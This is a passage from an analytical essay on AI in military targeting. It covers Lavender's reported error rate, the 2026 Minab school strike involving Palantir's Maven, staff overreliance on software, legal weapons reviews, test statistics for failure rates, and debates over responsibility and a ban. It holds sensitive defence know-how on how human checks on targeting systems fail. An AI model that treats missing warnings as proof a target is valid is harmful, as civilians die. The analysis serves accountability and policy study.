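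According to Abraham's sources, the army adopted the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The mistakes reportedly included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a militant's old phone.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. A 20-second check on a target's sex would hardly reduce that number, because a male policeman passes it as easily as a male fighter. In the formula, c was high because the officers looked at every case, but d was almost zero for men wrongly marked as militants. The 10% figure also doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed or how many of the people it wrongly marked were attacked.

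The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

Kahn and colleagues also say that the reports of operators having only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect". They cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* article and attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They do not explain what is wrong with the officers' accounts, but their point about commanders fits those accounts quite well, since Abraham's sources also said that superiors lowered the threshold when they wanted more targets.

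The two sides could partly be describing the same thing, because a database that combines intelligence and ranks people can function as a target list if officers treat it as one. To settle the matter, investigators would need logs of how long each check took, the sample behind the 90%, and a record of which marked people the army attacked. No independent investigator has published any of these. The 20 seconds and the 10% are claims by several insiders with direct knowledge, so they are serious evidence but not verified measurements.

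### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October, and officials planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon also delayed a separate review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

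The main American targeting database's entry for the school was years out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and the database still listed it as a Guard facility. By 2017, the school had its own entrances and walls separated it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. The school also had a website and a label on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur's *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

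The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that targeting staff used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This finding is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. The staff's imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school.

Staff used AI through the Maven Smart System, software by the American company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven and combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. They entered the site with its outdated classification, along with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the attack, relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated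 or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, like that of the students who stopped reading their gauges. According to the 24ur article, though, Bloomberg does not conclude that AI selected the school or ordered the strike. The public accounts also don't establish whether an algorithm ranked the site or only passed on what the database contained. NDTV carried an earlier Bloomberg report that American forces used Anthropic's AI tools in operations in Iran, but that alone is not evidence that the tools were involved in the school strike.

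People can make the same mistake without any AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Intelligence staff had been trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency and picked the wrong building. The databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at an address it had left three years before. An intelligence officer doubted the target and called colleagues, but nobody stopped the attack.

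The pace was different in 2026, when American and Israeli leaders wanted an overwhelming opening attack and hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Kahn and colleagues report that one American corps with Maven and 20 people had earlier matched a targeting cell that needed over 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This gain in efficiency also means that far fewer people look at each target.

The Pentagon had cut the staff who assess risks to civilians by about 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Bloomberg's sources could not tell whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. If each review took an hour, the remaining team member would have needed 25 working weeks to review 1,000 targets.

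A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council judged the strike more harshly in September. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence". According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

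Published death tolls differ:

- Iranian authorities gave 168 in March, as Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records. The judiciary's news agency counted at least 110 schoolchildren, although the 66 boys and 54 girls it listed add up to 120.
- The prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.
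- Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* gives at least 175.

The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed, and the UN mission's numbers are consistent with it. The mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two American strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Nobody has published a final independent count.

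### What more human approval would prevent

People approved the attacks on the Tornado, the Airbus and the school. Before firing at the Airbus, Rogers told his superior in Bahrain what he intended to do, and the superior agreed. That second approval was useless as a check because it was based on the same mistaken reports. Another approval would probably have failed in Minab too, since analysts, lawyers and commanders normally all help review a target.

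An additional approval helps when the approver has information that the machine and the first operator lack. An officer with a full picture of the airspace might well have recognised the Tornado as a returning aircraft, provided he could answer within a minute. Someone who opened an online map could have found the school in under a minute. A careful analyst with other records could also catch Lavender's alleged confusion of people with the same name, though hardly in 20 seconds.

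Requiring a separate decision to fire also prevents launches that nobody intended, such as the one that killed White. It might not have saved him, because a crew that believed the false ballistic missile track was real could have approved the shot. But the false track might have disappeared during even a short delay.

Human approval does little to prevent mistakes when everyone relies on the same outdated database, expects an attack or follows a rule that accepts too many civilian deaths. It is also useless when a person has no time to learn anything, as when a missile is ten seconds from a ship, and it may only slow the ship's defence. A supervisor can also stop an attack that should go ahead, and people may die as a result.

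Adding approvers can even let more mistakes through if each relies on the others. Suppose a second supervisor joins the one who checks half of all proposals, and each then checks only a quarter, expecting the other to catch any mistakes. The share of all proposals that are wrong and still get through rises from 7% to about 7.2% (10% × 0.85²).

Automatically comparing target data with other sources may be a better way to catch outdated information than requiring another signature. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check proposed targets against sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that look for facts that would disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. But staff may again treat the absence of a warning as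 proof that a target is valid. The Pentagon could measure this by secretly inserting known mistakes into target lists during exercises and counting how many its staff find when the software raises no alarm.

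## Testing, legal review and responsibility for wrongful attacks

Supervisors catch only some of a weapon's mistakes, so armies also try to find them before using it. Engineers test the weapon, and lawyers use the results to decide whether the law allows its use and on what conditions. If the weapon later kills the wrong people, the records of the tests and legal review are likely to be important evidence of who is to blame.

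### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that has joined the treaty to review any new weapon that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". This duty falls on governments, not manufacturers. It also covers imports, so a state that buys a drone abroad must determine for itself whether the drone is lawful. The treaty doesn't specify who in the government does the review or require the state to publish the result. More than 170 states have joined, but only a small minority have disclosed a standing procedure. The United States has not joined, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974.

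Legal reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also check whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could murder someone with it.

A lawyer who reviews a drone that hunts tanks needs to know how often it mistakes other vehicles for tanks, how engineers measured this, and where the army plans to send it. Reviewing a rifle doesn't require similar evidence about how well soldiers recognise uniforms. Wood and colleagues observe that whether a system's use is permissible depends far more on the context and limits of use than on the system itself. The most useful result of a review is therefore often a set of conditions, such as "only against armoured vehicles and only in open country".

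Such conditions can become outdated when engineers retrain the software. Suppose they add 5,000 pictures of a new enemy troop carrier that looks like a civilian lorry. The drone now recognises the carrier, but it also now mistakes one lorry in fifty for it. The drone attacks different things even though its airframe, warhead and name are the same. Moving unchanged software to a new place can have a similar effect, since classifiers make more errors in unfamiliar settings.

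The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS asks states to review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. This is sensible, but nobody can tell from a neural network's new weights whether a change is significant. Engineers have to test the retrained version to find out whether it needs a review, and that testing is much of the work the review requires.

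A full legal review of every update may be too slow in a war where developers change their software every few weeks. One possible model is the US Food and Drug Administration's system for AI-based medical devices, which lets makers obtain advance approval for specified kinds of update, along with the tests each update must pass. A weapons reviewer could similarly approve updates that add new enemy vehicles, on condition that the rate at which the software mistakes lorries for targets stays below a fixed limit.

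*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that systems able to alter their own program in real time almost certainly can't undergo the testing that armies must complete before fielding a weapon. A weapon that keeps learning during its mission may attack someone using a version of its program that no one has tested.

Article 36 applies only to weapons of war. No treaty requires a similar review of police robots or the gun detectors in schools, so the public depends for protection on purchasing rules, consumer law and lawsuits like the one in Baltimore County.

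### The senior review in the United States

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

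Before development, reviewers must verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that plans exist for realistic testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they need test results, including results against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must have completed a full review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

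Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- weapons meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, by hitting objects and not people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by hitting objects
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jammers

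Phalanx is exempt from the review when it defends a crewed ship against missiles. An American version of the SGR-A1 with an automatic mode would need the review because it targets people. So would the tank-hunting drone, because under the directive a model of tank isn't a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. Commanders need approval to use an exempt weapon in a non-exempt way, such as by turning an automatic anti-missile gun on swimmers. Exempt weapons must still pass tests and an ordinary legal review.

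The directive requires a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Like the GGE text, it does not define how much change that takes, so someone has to decide.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. It is probably smaller than it sounds, because the duties to test and to conduct a legal review also appear in parts of the directive that the waiver doesn't cover. But the waiver does remove the check by people outside the armed service that wants the weapon, who are the most likely to refuse.

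Outsiders can't tell whether officials have ever used this review, or whether it has stopped any weapon. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, also requires a yearly reassessment of it, but does not require any reviews to be published.

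There are signs that the Pentagon has too few people for some of this work. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment, so they could not have been relying on that monitoring to catch its errors. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage or were not weapons.

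Reviewers of counter-drone weapons are also under pressure to work faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo, signed by Defense Secretary Hegseth on 28 September, that calls for legal reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. Ten days may be enough for a jammer that resembles one already in service. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is fair, since an enemy drone that gets through can kill people. But a corrected version dated 5 November tells officials to log each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). That log will include reviewers who ask for another month of tests but not those who approve a bad weapon.

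### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose the chance of a wrongful attack in each trial is p. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true failure rate were 1%, testers would see 300 clean trials only about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300), so they can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. To show a rate under 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take almost six years at 100 trials a week.

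One failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. A system that makes one wrongful attack in 300 trials could therefore have a true failure rate of nearly 1.6%.

The number of trials needed also depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose the drone flies past 300 civilian vehicles in tests and ignores all of them. That shows a false-alarm rate under 1% *per vehicle*. In the earlier example, it passes 200 civilian vehicles on a four-hour flight. At 1% per vehicle, the chance of at least one false alarm on such a flight would be 87% (1 − 0.99^200). To show that this chance is below 1%, testers must show a rate under about 1 in 20,000 per vehicle, which takes some 60,000 trials without a false alarm. Tests with real tanks don't count towards this total, because they measure only misses.

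Testers can fly the drone unarmed along busy roads and record what it would have attacked, which makes it feasible to test on 60,000 vehicles. Surrender is much harder to test this way, because people have to act it out. Volunteers who know they are safe and have read the instructions will probably raise their hands more clearly than terrified men climbing out of a burning vehicle.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers film the same ten vehicles thirty times each, they have 300 recordings, but whether the drone mistakes a vehicle for a tank may depend almost entirely on the vehicle. They then have closer to ten independent trials, and for so few, the exact formula gives a bound of about 26%.

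Trials that don't resemble the battlefield are a more serious problem, because running more of them can't make up for the conditions they leave out. Suppose the testers carry out all 300 in clear weather, while a fifth of the drone's encounters in the war take place in fog. The clean record bounds the failure rate in clear weather at 1%, but not the rate in fog. As far as the trials show, the overall rate could be as high as 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%. Engineers would expect the drone to work at least some of the time in fog, but they would be relying on their knowledge of cameras rather than on the trials.

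With 30,000 clear-weather trials, the figure would still be about 20%. Thirty trials in fog, however, would bound the failure rate there at roughly 10% and the overall rate at about 3%, although combining the two bounds like this is a little rough. A tester with a limited budget should therefore spread the trials over the conditions the weapon will meet, especially those in which engineers expect trouble.

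Enemies also adapt after testing ends. The directive requires testing against adaptive adversaries, but testers can only try the tricks they think of.

Computer simulation can supply 30,000 trials overnight, and the rolling text encourages realistic simulations. These trials show only how the drone behaves in the simulated world, so if the programmers didn't include harvesters, the drone will never attack one there. Testers can partly check the simulation by using it to predict the results of live trials and counting how often the predictions are correct.

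Strictly speaking, retraining also resets the count of clean trials to zero, because it produces a different classifier. Engineers can quickly and cheaply rerun their recorded cases on the new version, but this only reveals whether it has become worse at those cases.

The directive doesn't set a maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and assigns an official to oversee work on minimum reliability thresholds. Without a published figure, outsiders can't calculate how many trials would be enough.

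Some officials would rather rely on experience in war. Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which of the Pentagon's new autonomous systems it buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat will quickly expose a drone that can't find tanks, but it is much worse at exposing one that attacks civilians. Engineers on a test range know what every object was, but often nobody inspects the site of a strike behind enemy lines, so a burnt-out tractor may be recorded as a destroyed military vehicle.

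### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Even a weapon with a very good test record could carry out a wrongful attack. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be responsible for such an attack. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would take too many resources.

Programmers seem the wrong people to blame. If they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong people, the army accepted that risk by using it. And the more a machine learns from experience, the less its programmers can foresee what it will do. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their grown children do.

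In Sparrow's example, the commander sent the aircraft into battle but didn't order the attack. Armies hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but this aircraft is meant to choose its own targets. Sparrow thinks that the more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish or reward them, and a machine can't suffer, so switching it off wouldn't punish it.

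He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the people killed in it. Fighting without meeting this condition treats enemies as if their deaths mattered too little for anyone to have to answer for them.

The argument is strongest for a machine that has its own reasons for attacking, which existing weapons do not have. A drone that destroys a harvester because it scored the harvester 0.93 as a tank is applying criteria that people trained, tested and approved. A weapon that rewrote its target profile in the field would be closer to Sparrow's aircraft, but Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon could hardly pass the necessary tests.

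### Replies to Sparrow

Command responsibility fits badly when an autonomous weapon makes a wrongful attack. Under this doctrine, a commander is liable for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone has no intentions, so it can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent or punish. But a general who learns that his officers keep launching drones into inhabited villages, and does nothing, can be liable under the doctrine for the officers' crimes.

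A more promising approach is to treat the launch itself as the commander's act. A commander who can't predict what a weapon will attack usually knows that he can't. If he launches it anyway, we can blame him for that decision, as we would blame a man who lets a savage dog loose in a park without knowing whom it will bite. The rolling text similarly prohibits using a weapon whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

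This reply answers much of Sparrow's moral worry, but criminal law often requires more than carelessness. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) for attacks on civilians, but not mere negligence. The UN mission on Minab found a failure that went beyond negligence, which was important for this reason.

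Armies can still punish negligence under their own rules, but they are often lenient even when people, not autonomous weapons, carried out the attack. The Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone for the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, saying the crew hadn't known they were firing at a hospital. Part of the responsibility gap that Sparrow attributes to autonomous weapons therefore already exists.

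A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whether or not any individual is found guilty, and Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes going further and making states liable for serious violations caused by autonomous weapons even when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

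Victims still need a way to claim compensation. When relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars claims arising from combat. Iran also sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. The families received this money only because their government took up the case. Sparrow could also reply that a government payment isn't what he meant by someone accepting responsibility.

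Others compare autonomous weapons with ordinary ones that malfunction. If a guided bomb's fin breaks and the bomb hits a house, investigators look into how the bomb was made and maintained, and may conclude that the strike was an accident. People don't generally conclude from this that all guided bombs are unethical.

Comparing a classifier's errors to a faulty bomb is helpful but not exact. A classifier with a 0.2% false-alarm rate that flags one civilian vehicle in 500 is performing as its test report predicted, not malfunctioning. In one respect this makes responsibility easier to assign, because somebody read that figure and approved the weapon. On the other hand, a drone can attack any vehicle in its search area that it misidentifies as a target, whereas a faulty bomb usually lands near a point that a person chose.

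An operator may also be blamed for the failure of a system he barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone". In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had reportedly been watching a television programme on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but so presumably were the people who expected one person to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely required her to intervene. An army that assigns a soldier to monitor an autonomous weapon in the same way may have someone to punish for a wrongful attack but little human control over the weapon.

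### One wrongful strike

Suppose the tank-hunting drone ordered to stay between the river and the railway destroys a combine harvester at 08:10, killing a farmer and his son. Suppose investigators then find that the manufacturer trained the classifier on pictures from winter and spring, none of which shows a harvester, and that the manual mentions this. The legal review approved the drone only for areas without farm traffic. Two weeks before the strike, a software officer installed a retrained version of the classifier, which nobody reviewed. The evening before the strike, a patrol reported that the harvest had begun.

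| Who | Possible ground | What someone would have to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The commander | War crime of attacking civilians | He meant to attack civilians or, before some courts, knew of the danger and accepted it. |
| The commander | Dereliction of duty under military law | He should have checked for farm traffic and failed to. |
| His superior | Command responsibility | The commander committed a crime, and the superior knew or should have known and didn't act. |
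| The software officer | Dereliction of duty | He knew or should have known that the new version needed a review. |
| The manufacturer | Liability for a defective product, or fraud | A defect caused the deaths, or the company hid what it knew. |
| The state | Violation of IHL | Its forces failed to take feasible precautions. |

The case against the commander depends mostly on the patrol's report. If he read it, knew about the condition in the legal review and launched the drone anyway, a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless. If the report was in his inbox and he didn't open it, he was probably negligent, which is a matter for his own army. If a staff officer forgot to forward it, the commander may have done nothing wrong, and investigators would turn to the staff officer. The commander's superior is liable only in the first case, and only if he had some reason to expect the launch.

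To blame the software officer, investigators have to show that the update made a difference. If the drone stored its video, they can run it through both versions of the software. Suppose the old version gives the harvester a score of 0.71 and the new one 0.93. With a threshold of 0.9, the old version would not have attacked. No one can repeat a human gunner's decision this exactly. But the test is possible only because this drone flies home after its attacks. A loitering munition destroys its records along with the target, unless it has transmitted them first.

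The manufacturer has a good defence, because it disclosed that the pictures were missing. Its defence would be much weaker if its engineers had seen the drone flag harvesters in a test and left this out of the manual. In the United States, military contractors also have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about.

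The case against the state is the easiest to prove. Its patrol had seen the harvest, its lawyers had set the condition, and checking one against the other would have taken minutes. The farmer's widow doesn't have to identify who failed to check, but she needs a court that will hear her or a government willing to press her claim.

Now suppose everyone had been careful. The training pictures included harvesters, the drone had ignored 60,000 civilian vehicles in varied and realistic trials, and a patrol had found the fields empty at dawn. The farmer arrived at 08:00 to rescue his crop before a storm, and the drone mistook his harvester for a tank. Nobody committed a crime or was negligent, and the state could plausibly argue that it had broken no rule. The farmer's widow would then receive compensation only if the state chose to pay or had accepted liability without fault, as Crootof proposes.

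## The case for prohibition, the case against, and the treaty talks

A better classifier would have recognised the harvester and spared the farmer. Many objections to autonomous weapons concern mistakes like this one and would no longer apply if engineers eliminated such mistakes. Other objections would apply even to a machine that never attacked the wrong person. If mistakes are the only problem, states can restrict these weapons until they work well enough, but no test result could justify letting a machine kill a person if doing so is wrong in itself.

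### Error and unpredictability

Critics who worry about error can point out that many machines may make the same mistake at once, which is a danger even if machines make no more mistakes than soldiers. If a soldier mistakes a broom for a rifle, the soldier beside him may well see that it is a broom, but a thousand drones with the same software will all make the mistake until someone notices and changes the software. An army of these drones could therefore have the same average error rate as an army of soldiers and still run a much greater risk of a massacre.

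A separate objection to autonomous weapons is that they can be unpredictable. Gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter, so they can plan around it. But a classifier can fail in ways nobody thought to test, which a commander can't plan for. The ICRC therefore wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, whatever their average accuracy.

Engineers can reduce both problems by testing in varied conditions, giving drones different software so they don't all share a flaw, and keeping missions short. These objections are therefore better reasons for strict limits or a moratorium than for a permanent ban. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to stop testing, producing and using such weapons until governments had agreed on rules for them.

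The ICRC warned in its August working paper that criminals, terrorists and armed groups might acquire autonomous weapons that target people. Better technology would increase this danger, because a weapon that recognises its victims more reliably is more useful to a murderer. A ban could reduce the danger even if, as its opponents can argue, murderers ignore treaties. Murderers rarely build their weapons from nothing, so there would be fewer to steal or copy if armies stopped ordering these weapons and companies stopped selling them. A ban would probably help less than the one on nerve gas has, because much of the technology is ordinary image-recognition software.

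### Dignity and the delegation of killing

In the same 2013 report, Heyns granted that autonomous weapons might one day obey the law and save lives on average. He asked whether letting them decide whom to kill would still be inherently wrong. In later articles he argued that it would be, unless people kept meaningful control. In his view, a human life is worth so much that a person must consider whether there is any alternative before ending it. A machine only matches sensor readings of the target to a profile, and the target can't appeal to its conscience.

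An episode from the Spanish Civil War shows what Heyns wanted to protect. George Orwell was waiting to shoot at enemy soldiers when one ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to fire, but he didn't, partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow human being rather than a Fascist. A machine that applied IHL perfectly would have fired. Even if Orwell had fired, the soldier would at least have faced an enemy who could see him as a person and hesitate.

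Most killing in modern war gives the victims no chance to appeal to the killer's conscience. An artillery crew twenty kilometres away never sees the people it hits. So either artillery violates dignity too, or an impersonal death isn't enough to violate it. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who is herself critical of autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 against basing the case against them on dignity alone. Heyns could answer that the gunners decided to fire at that position at that moment, whereas nobody made such a decision about a man whom a drone finds three hours after launch. This is a real difference, but its size depends on how long and how widely the weapon searches.

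A more painful reply is that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers clearing a building would kill ten civilians by mistake and a machine would kill three. The other seven would surely rather live than have a human decide on their deaths. Someone who puts dignity first can answer that we also refuse to torture prisoners when torture might save lives. But torture is plainly a terrible wrong to its victim, and it isn't obvious that being shot by a machine wrongs a person more than being shot by a frightened young soldier.

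The philosopher Peter Asaro made a different argument in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012, comparing killing in war with a criminal trial. A defendant has a right to a human judge, who can understand his situation and ask whether the rule ought to apply to him at all. A program would deprive him of that even if it reached the same verdicts as the best judges. Asaro argued that killing also requires human judgement, since a killing is arbitrary unless someone has weighed the reasons for it. A machine can apply criteria but can't weigh reasons, so in his view states have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to machines.

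The comparison fits policing better than war. An enemy soldier never gets anything like a hearing, and the law lets a human soldier shoot him in his sleep. It is also unclear how much a commander delegates. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that even a fully autonomous weapon is never entirely free of human involvement, because someone has to program its parameters and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. A commander who sends a drone to destroy every tank between a river and a railway has weighed the reasons for destroying those tanks, though for all of them at once.

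Asaro could reply that the reasons for destroying tanks in general may not apply to a tank whose crew is surrendering. That seems right, but it means the strength of his objection depends on how much is left to the machine's judgment. Very little is left to it when a drone is sent against four tanks that the commander is watching, and almost everything is when a drone searches a town for "fighters". His argument is therefore a good reason to ban the town search but a poor reason to ban the tank strike.

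### Robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, whose ethical governor was an attempt to program the law of war into a weapon, thinks that machines could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. He set out his reasons in a 2010 article:

- A robot doesn't have to protect itself. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier may shoot because waiting could kill him, while a robot can wait until it is sure.
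- It doesn't feel fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
- It doesn't bend the evidence to fit what it expects, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did.
- It can combine more sensors, faster, than a person can.
- It can watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

Arkin compared his robots with real soldiers. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians or needlessly damaged their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Heyns conceded part of Arkin's case: robots wouldn't act out of spite or panic, and wouldn't rape anyone unless somebody programmed them to cause such suffering. Arkin preferred a moratorium to a ban, so that nobody would use the machines until they outperformed people.

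Some of these benefits don't require autonomy. A soldier who operates a checkpoint robot from a bunker isn't in danger either, so he can also wait. He may still be angry, or see what he expects to see, as the drone crews in Kabul did. Software has no emotions, but it can also misidentify targets. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 used criteria for a hostile missile that were so broad that they fitted a friendly aircraft.

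A machine feels no anger, but it also feels no mercy and won't disobey orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, which thousands of civilians had gathered to defend. Engineers could program a robot to refuse such an order, but the people giving the order would probably control the programming.

Arkin also compares only the rate of mistakes, but the harm to civilians depends on how many there are. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and 10 hit the wrong people. A machine with half that error rate would hit the wrong people in 5 of 100 attacks. But if it is cheap and puts no soldiers at risk, the army may use it for 300 attacks, and 15 of those would hit the wrong people.

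The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller took the comparison with soldiers further in a 2023 article about the concept of "the human" in criticism of autonomous weapons. He argued that nearly all the critics measure the machine against an idealised soldier who deliberates calmly, understands the situation and feels compassion for his enemy. But according to research in psychology, people under stress rely on crude shortcuts, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and find it easier to kill enemies they have stopped seeing as human. If real soldiers seldom deliberate in the way Heyns and Asaro describe, replacing them with machines that don't deliberate means losing less than the two writers suppose.

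The Kabul strike and the shooting down of the Iranian airliner both support Heller, but Heyns and Asaro have two good answers. First, the law holds soldiers to an ideal because they often fall short of it, and it can punish a soldier for failing to stop and think. Second, the same flawed people would write the target profiles and set the thresholds, so their anger or haste can affect a machine before it reaches the battlefield. The Israeli officers who described Lavender said their superiors lowered the threshold when they wanted more targets.

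Comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines would also be unfair. The case that autonomy saves lives is convincing for defending against missiles at sea, since no gunner could do the job by hand. Arkin and Heller have shown that soldiers leave plenty of room for improvement when the targets are people on land, but not that any existing machine is better. No army has published the error rates that would settle the question.

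### Whether existing law is enough

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both worked at the US Naval War College, wrote *Out of the Loop* in response to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. They concluded that a complete ban would be "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

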